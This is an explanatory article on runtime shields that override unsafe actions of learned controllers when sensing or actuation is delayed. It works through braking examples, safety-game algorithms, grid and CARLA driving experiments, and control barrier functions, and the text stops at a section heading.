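# Runtime shielding of learned controllers under actuation or sensing delay

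## What does a runtime shield do, and why does a delay break it?

A runtime shield checks each action a controller proposes while the machine is running, and replaces any action that could break a safety rule. The controller is usually a learned one, which means it is a trained control policy, typically a neural network, that nobody has proved safe. The machine it controls, such as a car or a robot, is called the plant. The environment is everything else that affects safety and that the controller does not command, such as other cars and pedestrians.

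Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward. Designers can subtract reward for dangerous actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't guarantee safety, because even a fully trained policy may still pick an unsafe action. A shield provides the guarantee outside the policy. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write it as a function that takes the plant's state and the controller's desired input and returns the input that the plant will receive. The function's first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as close as possible to the desired input. Because the shield doesn't depend on how the controller chose its input, the safety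 proof gets no harder when the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining.

The idea predates its use on neural networks. Control engineers often call it a "safety filter", and Hobbs and colleagues call it "run time assurance". They open with an example in which the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

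### Replacing, restricting and switching

A post-shield checks the action the controller has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield acts before the choice, giving the controller a list of allowed actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both using the risk of an action in a given state, which is the probability of eventually breaking the rule after taking that action if every later action is the safest available. Their pre-shield lists all actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies. Their post-shield applies the same threshold to the chosen action and substitutes a safe one, such as braking, if the risk is too high.

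The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while a post-shield works with almost any algorithm. However, Könighofer and colleagues warn that carelessly overwriting actions during training can credit a reward to an action that was never taken.

Some designs switch to a complete backup controller. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a trained network scores the safety of each velocity command to a walking robot, and a backup policy takes over when the score falls below a threshold. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses this kind of switch as one baseline for a robot hand; another baseline executes the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, which disturbs the task less. These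 designs share the three parts described in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026): a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that decides when and how far the fallback applies.

Shields also tend to step in late by design, because they should leave the controller alone as long as they can. A shield that braked whenever a wall came into view would be safe but useless. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* that a shield therefore has to compute the latest time at which it can still enforce safety, or the last recoverable moment. Most of the trouble with delays arises because a shield that waits until this moment has no time to spare.

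### Obeying the rule is not enough

The safe set is the set of states that satisfy the safety rule. For a car approaching a wall, it contains every state in which the car has not touched the wall. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from the wall, moving at 100 miles per hour (about 45 m/s), to show why a controller cannot rely on this set alone. The car is still in the safe set, but a crash is already certain because the car would need about 200 m to stop if it braked at 5 m/s².

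So a shield must keep the system inside a smaller region, called here the recoverable part of the safe set, from which some sequence of available actions preserves safety indefinitely. Other names for this region vary. Hobbs and colleagues call it the "safe set" and use "constraint set" for all the states that satisfy the rule. Könighofer and colleagues call it the "winning region", after the safety games they use to compute it, which are models in which the environment plays as an opponent.

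The size of the recoverable part depends on what the plant can do. A car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so better brakes enlarge the recoverable part and higher speed shrinks it. An action is safe only if it leaves the system in the recoverable part, whatever the environment does next. A shield therefore has to account for what could happen after an action, even without delay. Whether the action is safe depends on the state in which it takes effect. Without delay, that is the state the sensors currently report.

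Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it, and a delay is easy to leave out.

### Where the time goes

Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, list the usual places where control systems lose time:

- **Sensing and computation.** Filtering noise out of sensor data takes time, and so does recognising objects. A low sampling rate adds more, because a change can go unnoticed until the next sample.
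- **Communication.** A command to a drone may have to cross the internet first.
- **Actuation.** Motors, hydraulics and heavy arms have to overcome inertia before they respond.
- **Coordination.** One component may wait for another to finish, or a low-priority task for a high-priority one.

Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, put typical delays at milliseconds in robots, a few tenths of a second in automated vehicles, and 0.5 to 1 s in the powertrain of a passenger car.

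The shield can also cause delay. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes its safety rules in ordinary language. In its more careful mode, which samples and compares many candidate actions, the filter took more than four times its budget of 50 ms per decision. Task performance did not suffer, but only because the simulator paused until the filter finished, which physical hardware cannot do.

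Sensing delay is the time between an event and the moment the controller and the shield learn of it. Actuation delay is the time between issuing a command and its taking effect. Together they create a delay window, the interval between the latest known state and the moment an action chosen now takes effect. During that window, the plant carries out committed actions, which are commands that the controller or shield has already issued and can no longer change. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) models them as a queue of constant length, where a delay of $m$ steps means that $m$ committed actions are always waiting. A car that issues a command every 0.1 s and has an actuation delay of 1 s has ten commands in the queue.

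### A car and a fixed obstacle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 40$ m to stop. Its shield lets the learned controller keep the car at this speed for as long as possible and then commands full braking, but the designers did not account for an actuation delay of 1 s.

In the shield's model, 40 m from the obstacle is the last point at which the car can brake in time, so the shield issues the braking command there. For the next second, the actions already committed keep the car at 20 m/s, and it covers another 20 m. Braking starts with 20 m left, half of what the car needs. Since $v^2 = 20^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 20 = 200$, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

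The correct threshold adds the distance covered during the window to the stopping distance:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 + 40 = 60 \text{ m},$$

where $\tau$ is the delay. A shield that commands braking at 60 m stops the car just short of the obstacle.

A shield that ignores the delay lets the car hit the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2av\tau}$, provided braking starts before impact. Because this speed grows with the square root of the delay, even a small delay can do substantial harm, and cutting the delay to a quarter only halves the impact speed.

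| Actuation delay | Distance at which braking must be commanded | Impact speed if the command comes at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 42 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 45 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 10 m/s |
| 1 s | 60 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 2 s | 80 m | 20 m/s (no braking before impact) |

The figure of 60 m is right only if the queue holds the speed constant. If the committed actions accelerate the car at 2 m/s² instead, the car covers 21 m during the window and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 48.4 m to stop, so the threshold rises to about 69 m. If the queue already contains a full second of hard braking, the car covers 17.5 m, slows to 15 m/s and needs another 22.5 m, for a total of 40 m, the delay-free figure. A correct shield therefore needs the queue as well as the distance and speed, because the queue determines the state in which the next command will act.

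The other kinds of shield fail in the same way. Between 60 m and 40 m, a pre-shield that doesn't model the delay would still list "hold speed" as an allowed action. A switching shield would switch to its backup controller too late for the backup to help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, therefore requires any safe switching scheme to leave enough lead time for sensing and switching.

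Simulations with a moving car ahead show the same failure. Molnar and colleagues gave an automated car a delay of 1 s and a safety filter designed for no delay. The car broke its safe-distance rule even while the vehicle in front cruised at constant speed. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, used a delay of 1.2 s. Their car started at 20 m/s with a target speed of 24 m/s, 105 m behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. The filter without delay compensation braked too late and broke both the safe-distance rule and the acceleration limit. A late correction must be larger, and it may exceed the car's braking capacity.

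When Cano Córdoba and colleagues built the delay into the shield of a simulated car, the shield braked earlier for longer delays, as the formula suggests.

### Adding the delays together

The same crash happens if the 1 s delay is in the sensors and the brakes act instantly, because the shield reads 40 m when the true distance is 20 m. It also happens if the delay is split, with 0.4 s in the sensors and 0.6 s in the brakes. When the reading is 40 m, the car is really at 32 m, and it travels another 12 m before the brakes engage, so braking again starts at 20 m.

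*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) proves a general version. With an actuation delay of $k_a$ steps, the controller must choose the action that takes effect at time $t$ at time $t - k_a$. With a sensing delay of $k_o$ steps, its newest observation then dates from $t - k_a - k_o$. It also remembers the commands it has already issued, which take effect up to time $t-1$. It would have the same information under a pure sensing delay of $k_a + k_o$ steps, so the same decision rule produces the same behaviour, with the same probabilities, in both systems. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds the time spent computing an action as a third delay and also uses only the total. The result applies to a shielded controller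 too, because it also chooses each action from past observations and commands.

A designer can build a shield for one kind of delay and use it for any mixture if some conditions hold. Sintes and colleagues assume that delays are fixed and that commands take effect in the order they were issued. The decision rule may use the history but not the clock time at which it runs. Other agents must not be able to observe the queue, and a car that turns on its indicator as soon as it has scheduled a lane change would arguably break that condition. Both versions of the system must also begin with the same information and the same first few actions, which the researchers call arguably their strongest condition. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, adds that the controller must finish each decision before the next observation arrives. Otherwise it must choose an action without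 knowing its previous one.

A shield that keeps the full record of observations and commands always has enough information. Engineers would rather store only the last known state and the commands issued since, which is enough when the plant's motion depends only on its own state and commands. Sintes and colleagues tested this shorter record on a grid where two agents had to pass through one narrow gap and could block each other. The equivalence between sensing and actuation delay failed there because neither agent's queue of commands includes what the other has done in the meantime.

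The single total also hides differences in when signals arrive, which matter more in practice. A car can read its own speed from its wheels almost at once, while a pedestrian's position must first pass through a camera and a recognition program. Figures collected in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) put people's fastest reactions to signals from their own bodies at 50 to 100 ms, and to sight, sound and the other outward senses at around 200 ms. *QuadKAN* (2025) allows for the same gap in a four-legged robot by training the controller with one random delay on the body sensors and another on the depth camera. In the intersection experiment of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, only the observation of the other car is delayed.

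Strictly, each signal has its own delay window, which is the actuation delay plus that signal's sensing delay. A designer who wants a single number has to use the longest window, which is safe but discards fresh information and makes the shield more cautious than necessary. Using the shortest is dangerous. Suppose the brakes of the car above respond after 0.6 s, its speed reading is immediate, and its distance reading is 0.4 s old. A shield that allows only for the 0.6 s sets its threshold at 52 m. When the measured distance is 52 m, the true distance is 44 m, so braking starts at 32 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

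Commands can also have different delays, since one actuator may respond sooner than another. Molnar and colleagues mention parallel work that uses the faster inputs to keep a system safe until the slower ones take effect.

### The first delay window

Suppose a shield starts running at time 0, and let $\tau$ be the actuation delay. The shield's first command takes effect at time $\tau$. Until then, the plant's path depends only on its state at time 0, the commands already in the queue, and what the environment does, so the path would be the same with a better shield or none at all. If the plant hits the obstacle before time $\tau$, no shield that started at time 0 could have prevented it.

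Every guarantee for a shield under delay therefore has to assume a safe start. Kiss and colleagues write that the filter has "no authority" over the first window, so their theorem requires the initial commands to keep the system in the safe region until the filter's own commands arrive. Molnar and colleagues make the same assumption, and where other road users matter they extend it to the plant and its environment together. No shield design can remove this assumption, because the delay makes it necessary.

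It is tempting to read the assumption as "no collision during the first window", and that would be too weak. Switch on the shield of the example car 50 m from the obstacle, with a queue that holds the speed at 20 m/s. During the first second the car moves from 50 m to 30 m and touches nothing. At 30 m the brakes finally respond, the car needs 40 m, and it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The car obeyed the rule throughout the window and came out of it beyond saving. A safe start means that the plant breaks no rule during the first window and also ends it in the recoverable part of the safe set. The two theorems cover both demands at once, because the region that they require the system to stay in contains only states from which a suitable command can keep it there. (The researchers describe the region with a control barrier function, a function that is non-negative exactly on it.)

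The assumption is needed only for the first window. After that, the shield has checked every committed action and passed it only if the plant would still be recoverable when the action took effect. Safety carries over from one window to the next as long as those checks are correct.

A robot standing still in an empty room with nothing in its queue meets the condition easily. It is harder to meet when a shield takes over from a human driver at speed, because the driver's last second of commands is still in the queue. If the driver of the car above was holding a steady 20 m/s, the guarantee begins only if at least 60 m of road remain at the moment of takeover.

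## How is a shield computed for a known worst-case delay?

In the braking example, one formula gave the right threshold because the obstacle stood still. If other cars or people can move, the safe action depends on what they might do next. Engineers then usually model the situation as a game between the controller and the environment, solve it before the machine runs, and store the solution in a table that the shield uses. The basic version of this method divides time into steps and assumes a delay of $\delta$ steps, the worst case the designers expect. Because sensing and actuation delays add up, the method can treat their sum as a single sensing delay.

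### The game without delay

A safety game has a finite set of states, some of them unsafe, and two players who take turns. The controller chooses an action, and the environment then chooses one of the possible next states. The controller loses as soon as the game reaches an unsafe state and wins if that never happens. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even if it represents pedestrians who want to avoid a collision, so that the result holds whatever they do.

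The solution works backwards from the unsafe states. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, describe the standard procedure. It starts with the set of unsafe states, $E_0$, and keeps adding states of two kinds:

- states where the environment moves next and at least one of its moves leads into the set;
- states where the controller moves next and every one of its actions leads into the set.

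After $i$ repetitions, the set $E_i$ contains every state from which the environment can force a violation within $i$ moves. The game has finitely many states, so the set eventually stops growing. The states that remain outside it form the recoverable part of the safe set.

The shield's table then permits, in each recoverable state, every action that keeps the system recoverable whatever the environment does next. Game theorists call this table the maximally permissive winning strategy because it includes the behaviour of every other winning strategy. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, explain that it suits a shield because it blocks an action only if nothing could guarantee safety afterwards, so no shield with the same guarantee interferes less. Without delay, the table needs one entry per state. The time to compute it grows in proportion to the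 number of states times the number of actions.

### A grid small enough to solve by hand

The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses a grid example that readers can check on paper. The grid has seven columns and nine rows, and (3,4) means column 3, row 4. A robot must never stand on (4,4) or (6,7). In each step, the controller moves the robot one square up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. The environment then does the same, as a gust of wind might.

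Without delay, the controller's move must leave the robot at least two horizontal or vertical steps from both forbidden squares, because the environment can then push it one square. The controller has such a move from every square except the forbidden ones, so all the other squares are recoverable on its turn.

Now add a delay of one step. The latest reading puts the robot at (3,4), immediately to the left of a forbidden square, and the queue holds one committed action, "up". Before the next action takes effect, the robot will move up to (3,5), and the environment will push it to a neighbouring square or leave it alone. That gives five possible current states, where "current" means at the moment the new action acts. For each of them, the delay-free solution lists the safe actions:

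| Where the robot may be | Safe actions from there |
|---|---|
| (3,5), not pushed | left, up, stay |
| (2,5), pushed left | all five |
| (4,5), pushed right | left, right, up |
| (3,6), pushed up | all five |
| (3,4), pushed down | left, up, down |

"Left" and "up" are the only actions that appear in every row, so the shield blocks all others. Cano Córdoba also arrives at these two actions.

Simpler methods fail here. A shield that ignored the delay would treat the reading as the robot's current position and use the last row, which permits "down". If the environment has pushed the robot right, to (4,5), that action puts it on the forbidden square. A shield that accounted for the queue but assumed no push would use the first row, which permits "stay". At (4,5), staying leaves the robot next to the forbidden square, and one downward push puts it on that square. A shield that did not keep track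 of its queue could permit no action, because the committed action might have been "right", which would move the robot directly onto (4,4).

The shield has to check every possible state, and sometimes no action is safe from all of them. Suppose the reading is (5,4) and the queue again holds "up". The robot may then be at (5,5) or any of its four neighbours. Each of those squares has three or more safe actions, but no action is safe from all five. "Right" is safe from four of them, but from (5,6) it leads to (6,6), next to the forbidden square (6,7). This combination of reading and queue is therefore a dead end, even though every square the robot might occupy is recoverable. The shield has to block any earlier action that could lead to such a combination. In this grid, the rule already blocks those actions when the delay is one step, but in general the algorithm has to find and remove the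 dead ends.

### Why the direct method grows exponentially

The hand calculation extends to longer delays one step at a time. Write $\xi_0(s)$ for the set of actions that the delay-free table permits in state $s$. For a delay of $\delta$ steps, let $s$ be the latest known state and $a_1, \dots, a_\delta$ the committed actions, oldest first. Let $N(s, a_1)$ be the set of states that can follow once $a_1$ has acted and the environment has moved. Then, before the removal of dead ends,

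$$\xi_\delta(s;\, a_1, \dots, a_\delta) \;=\; \bigcap_{s' \in N(s, a_1)} \xi_{\delta-1}(s';\, a_2, \dots, a_\delta).$$

After the oldest committed action takes effect, the problem is the same but with one less step of delay. The next state $s'$ is unknown, so the shield keeps only the actions that are safe for every possible $s'$. Applying the formula $\delta$ times covers all possible current states.

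The direct way to solve the delayed game is to make the queue part of the state. In each step of this enlarged game, the controller adds an action to the back of the queue, the action at the front moves the plant, and the environment responds. Nothing in the enlarged game is hidden, so the ordinary backward search solves it. Chen and colleagues prove that the controller can guarantee safety in the enlarged game exactly when it can in the delayed game.

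The drawback is that the number of combinations of state and queue grows exponentially with the delay. With $|A|$ actions there are $|A|^\delta$ possible queues, and each can occur together with each state. The grid above has 63 squares and five actions, which gives 315 combinations for a delay of one step, 7,875 for three, and about 615 million for ten, the number of commands in the car's queue in the earlier example. Halving the time step to make the model more accurate doubles the number of steps in the delay, which squares the number of queues.

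A shield can sometimes discard part of the queue, but Cano Córdoba proves that it must store at least $\delta - r + 1$ of its own commands, where $r$ is the smallest number of steps in which the system could get from its starting state to an unrecoverable one. If $r$ is three and the delay $\delta$ is five steps, the shield must store at least three commands, and each further step of delay adds one to this minimum. Chen and colleagues describe games in which any winning strategy needs memory that grows exponentially with the delay, so a cleverer encoding cannot always avoid the growth.

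### Removing lost states at each delay

Chen and colleagues avoid most of this growth in practice by working up to the full delay gradually. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Solve the delay-free game.
2. Raise the delay by one step. For each state and queue, work out the permitted actions from the previous table, using the intersection above.
3. Wherever no action is left, delete every earlier action that could lead to that combination. This may empty further entries, so continue backwards until nothing changes.
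4. Check that at least one opening sequence is left. The controller has to choose its first $\delta$ actions before any observation arrives, so these are fixed in advance. If no sequence is left, stop, because no shield exists for this delay.
5. Otherwise return to step 2, until the delay reaches $\delta$.

Discarding lost states as the algorithm runs is sound because a longer delay never helps the controller. A controller that can guarantee safety with a delay of five steps can also do so with a delay of three, by holding each decision back for two steps. So any state lost with a delay of three steps is also lost with a delay of five, and the algorithm never has to recheck it. When step 4 fails, the designer also learns the exact delay at which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

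In the worst case, the incremental algorithm takes as long as the direct method. The time saved depends on how many states it eliminates early, and it eliminated a great many in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In these tests, a robot had to avoid a child in a small room with obstacles. Chen and colleagues count the controller's move and the environment's move as separate steps, so their delay of 2 is one step here. In a room of 4 by 4 squares, the robot could stay safe with a delay of one step but not one and a half. The incremental algorithm established this in 0.25 s, while the direct method, using the same basic solver, took almost 18 minutes. In a 7-by-7 room, the incremental algorithm took 52 s, and the direct method had no answer after an hour. Across these rooms, the incremental algorithm examined only about 1% of the states in the enlarged game.

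The comparison with a better solver was closer. SafetySynth, which had won several annual solver competitions, stores whole sets of states in compressed form. Chen and colleagues gave it the enlarged game for a 7-by-7 room and a child that moves only left or down. With no delay, SafetySynth took 1.2 s and the incremental algorithm took 3.6 s. At two and a half steps of delay, SafetySynth took 2,225 s and the incremental algorithm took 33 s. Restricting the child's moves also let the robot tolerate a delay of two steps instead of one. The delay a shield can tolerate therefore depends on what the environment can do as well as on the plant.

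The same pruning is also useful when there is no delay. In their 2026 work on higher-order safety, Cano and colleagues apply it to shields that must limit speed and acceleration as well as position. Their algorithm solves for the speed limit first, discards every sequence of positions that breaks it, and only then considers acceleration. This substantially reduces the computation needed to build the shield.

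Chen and colleagues show that a table built for a delay of $\delta$ steps also remains valid when time-stamped messages arrive early or out of order or, within limits, are lost. Larsen and Zimmermann study delayed games in continuous time.

### Delay games, where the delay helps the controller

An older branch of game theory, going back to work by Hosch and Landweber in 1972, studies "delay games". The name is misleading for anyone interested in shields, because the delay normally helps the controller. One player has to announce its moves several turns ahead, and the other player, normally the controller, sees them before answering, like a driver who knows the next three moves of every other car.

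In *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2025) connect the two kinds of game by swapping the players' roles. A delayed controller must commit to its actions early, so it corresponds to the player who announces moves in advance. They prove that a controller can guarantee safety with a delay of $k$ steps exactly when the announcing player can guarantee a win against a lookahead of $k$ moves.

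This is surprising, because the opponent in a delay game sees the committed actions, and a pedestrian cannot see a car's queue. Chen and colleagues had written that swapping the players does not turn one kind of game into the other. But the difference doesn't matter for the controller's guarantee, which has to hold against every sequence of moves, including those that a pedestrian would make only by very bad luck, so an opponent who sees the queue can do nothing worse than one who happens to guess it.

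A game with a delayed controller and a game in which the opponent has lookahead are no longer equivalent once chance counts. Chen and colleagues give the example of a game in which the environment shows heads or tails and the controller has to repeat it. With any delay the controller can only guess, and because it may guess right, neither side is guaranteed to win. Fränzle and colleagues show that for any rational probability, there is a game that a delayed controller wins with exactly that probability, while an opponent with lookahead would beat it every time. So when the algorithm reports that a situation is lost, safety is no longer certain, but the controller might still have a good chance of escaping.

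The connection also let Fränzle and colleagues carry over results about how hard these problems are:

- **Every delay.** Deciding whether a controller can stay safe under every possible delay is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can do it with a moderate amount of memory, but that the problem is among the hardest of that kind, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.
- **A decisive delay.** For each game there is a delay beyond which nothing changes. A controller that can guarantee safety at that delay can do so at any longer one. Chen and colleagues had conjectured this. The decisive delay is at most exponential in the size of the game, and some games need one that long. Counting each player's move as a step, there are games of size roughly $n$ in which the controller is safe at a delay of $2^n$ and loses at $2^n + 2$.
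- **One given delay.** Deciding whether a controller can stay safe at a particular delay is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The exact difficulty is still open, and the known upper bound is doubly exponential time.

These results concern the worst games anyone can construct. They rule out a general shortcut, such as testing a few short delays and concluding that longer ones are fine too. The escape games, by contrast, reached their limit after one or two steps.

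### Choosing the replacement action

In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues introduced delay-resilient shields, which use the table from Chen's algorithm to check a controller's actions. The table is computed in advance, so while the machine runs, the shield only looks up the latest known state and its queue. In a poster on the same work, they describe the added running time as negligible.

A post-shield has to pick one of the permitted actions whenever it blocks a proposed one, and a poor choice may force it to step in again soon afterwards. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two rules for the choice, each based on a score for states:

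- **Controllability** is the longest delay under which a state can still be safe, given a suitable queue. In the grid above, every permitted square is controllable with a delay of two steps. With three steps, (5,5), (6,6), (7,7) and (7,8) are lost, so those four squares score 2.
- **Robustness** is the length of the shortest path from a state to an unsafe one.

The current state is unknown, so the shield averages the score over all the states that each permitted action could lead to, and takes the action with the highest average. The average treats all moves of the environment as equally likely, which they seldom are in real traffic. Because the shield uses the average only to choose among actions that are already safe, a wrong assumption makes its choices worse but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

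Robustness takes much less computation, since it needs only one search through the states, while controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to some cutoff. In theory the scores can differ by any amount. If the environment never has a choice, the controller can predict everything, so a state right beside danger is still controllable under any delay. A state many steps from danger can be uncontrollable if the environment makes an early choice that the controller observes too late. In the experiments, both rules gave the same replacement in most states.

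### What the delay cost in a grid world

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a larger version of the robot-and-child game. The robot collected treasures that appeared at random places in a grid with four dead ends, while the child chased it with some randomness. The robot could move up to three squares at a time and the child only one. Each game lasted 2,000 steps, and each figure below is the average of 100 games. The thesis repeats the experiment with an added row of results for pre-shields.

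| | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, robustness rule | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures, controllability rule | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, robustness rule | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, controllability rule | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

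With the robustness rule, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures under three steps of delay than under none, and the shield intervened 34% more often. This is because the set of possible current states grows with the delay. The child could be in more places, so the shield keeps the robot further from where the child was last seen. More than half of the drop in treasures came with the first step of delay.

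The pre-shield let the robot collect the most at every delay, but it also intervened the most. The controllability rule needed fewer interventions than the robustness rule at delays of up to two steps, but not at three. One likely cause is that Cano Córdoba and colleagues computed controllability only up to a delay of three steps. A shield built for that delay keeps the robot in states that are controllable at that delay, so all of those states have the same top score and the rule cannot distinguish between them.

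### Driving tests in CARLA

The more realistic tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. Cano Córdoba and colleagues believe they were the first to connect a shield to a simulator of this kind. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights or signs. The shield protected one car and received delayed observations of the other. In the second, the protected car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk.

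The model turned continuous driving into a game with finitely many states by rounding each car's distance from the crossing to steps of 2 m, up to 100 m, and its speed to steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s. In each 0.5 s step of the game, a car could accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², or coast. By design, the model overestimated how fast cars accelerate and underestimated how well they brake. It counted two cars as colliding when they were equally far from the crossing. This rule is crude, since two cars 50 m away are in no danger yet, while one at the crossing and another 2 m from it may well touch.

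The model allowed pedestrians to move 1 m in any direction per step. A state was unsafe if the car was going faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. With a three-step delay, the shield therefore had to account for a pedestrian being up to 3 m from the observed position.

The shields prevented every collision between cars across a range of starting positions and speeds, with delays of up to 1.5 s. Longer delays made the ride less smooth. The shield braked early in case the other car did the worst thing possible, released the brake when an observation showed that it had not, and then often braked again. The shield also began braking earlier for pedestrians as the delay grew.

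The time needed to compute the shields rose steeply:

| Delay | Car scenario | Pedestrian scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s (1 step) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s (2 steps) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s (3 steps) | 167 s | 119 s |

After the first step, each further step multiplied the computation time by about 3.5. This is close to the factor of three by which the number of queues grows when there are three actions, so pruning did not remove the exponential growth here. These times matter little for a computation that runs once, before the car is on the road. But if the time kept growing by a factor of 3 to 3.5 per step, ten steps would take between four and twelve days in the car scenario. The two-car model has about 1.1 million states, so a full table for ten steps would have nearly 70 billion entries. The coarse time step of 0.5 s kept the tests feasible.

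Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shield with CARLA's standard driving program, modified to drive more recklessly, rather than with a learned controller. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the driver, but the number of interventions and the smoothness of the ride do, and a neural network could behave quite differently from the modified program. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the shield prevents collisions than of how well a learned driver would perform under it.

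The guarantee is also limited, because the simulated car sometimes reached a state in which the shield permitted no action. The algorithm removes every path to such a state in the game, but the game only approximates the simulator. A car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m in half a second, and the model rounds its position to a multiple of 2 m, so each step can introduce an error of up to a metre. The car broke no safety rule even in these cases, but the proof doesn't cover them. According to the thesis, the shield's behaviour is undefined once the real system leaves the model. The pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration probably provided the safety margin. A finer model would make such cases rarer, but it would have more states and, if the time steps were also shorter, a longer queue.

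## How does a shield predict the state of the machine it protects?

The tables that solve a safety game become huge because they store an answer for every queue of committed actions. Most of those answers are unnecessary for the machine itself, because engineers can model how it responds to commands. A car's shield can run the queue through a model of how the car responds to throttle and brakes, calculate the state the car will be in when the next command acts, and check the command against that state. Control engineers call this predictor feedback. It treats speed and distance as continuous quantities instead of rounding them to a grid, and it is simplest when nothing else moves, as with the fixed obstacle in the braking example.

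### The barrier condition without delay

The check usually relies on a control barrier function $h$, which is non-negative exactly where the shield must keep the plant. For the car, a natural choice is the spare distance

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the hardest possible braking, 5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the car has 20 m to spare. When $h$ reaches zero, only full braking can prevent a crash.

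A shield could wait for that moment, but the barrier condition steps in earlier and more smoothly by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes if the plant receives input $u$ in state $x$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, often $\gamma h$ for a constant $\gamma$. This means $h$ can fall quickly when the state is far from danger but must not fall at the boundary.

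*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses the condition $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$, where $h$ is the safety margin and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Each step may use up at most a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining margin, so at least $(1-\lambda)^k h(x_0)$ is left after $k$ steps. If the plant starts in a safe state, the margin therefore never becomes negative.

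For the car, the distance shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed changes at the rate $u$, which is negative during braking. This gives $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s may still accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 80 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake fully. With a larger $\gamma$, the shield intervenes later and the car brakes more abruptly.

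The shield still has to choose among the inputs that satisfy the condition. It takes the one closest to the controller's desired input $u_d$:

$$\min_u \; \|u-u_d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the input enters the plant's equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization that computers solve quickly. Molnar and colleagues give its explicit solution for a plant with no input limits. Let $\phi_0 = \dot h(x,u_d)+\alpha(h(x))$, which is negative when the desired input breaks the condition, and let the row vector $\phi_1$ describe how strongly each input affects $\dot h$. As long as $\phi_1$ is not zero, the shield issues

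$$u = u_d + \max(-\phi_0,\,0)\,\frac{\phi_1^{\top}}{\|\phi_1\|^2}.$$

The shield passes an acceptable input unchanged and makes the smallest correction to any other input that meets the condition. The car has only one input, so the shield issues the lower of the desired acceleration and the bound above.

### Running the model through the queue

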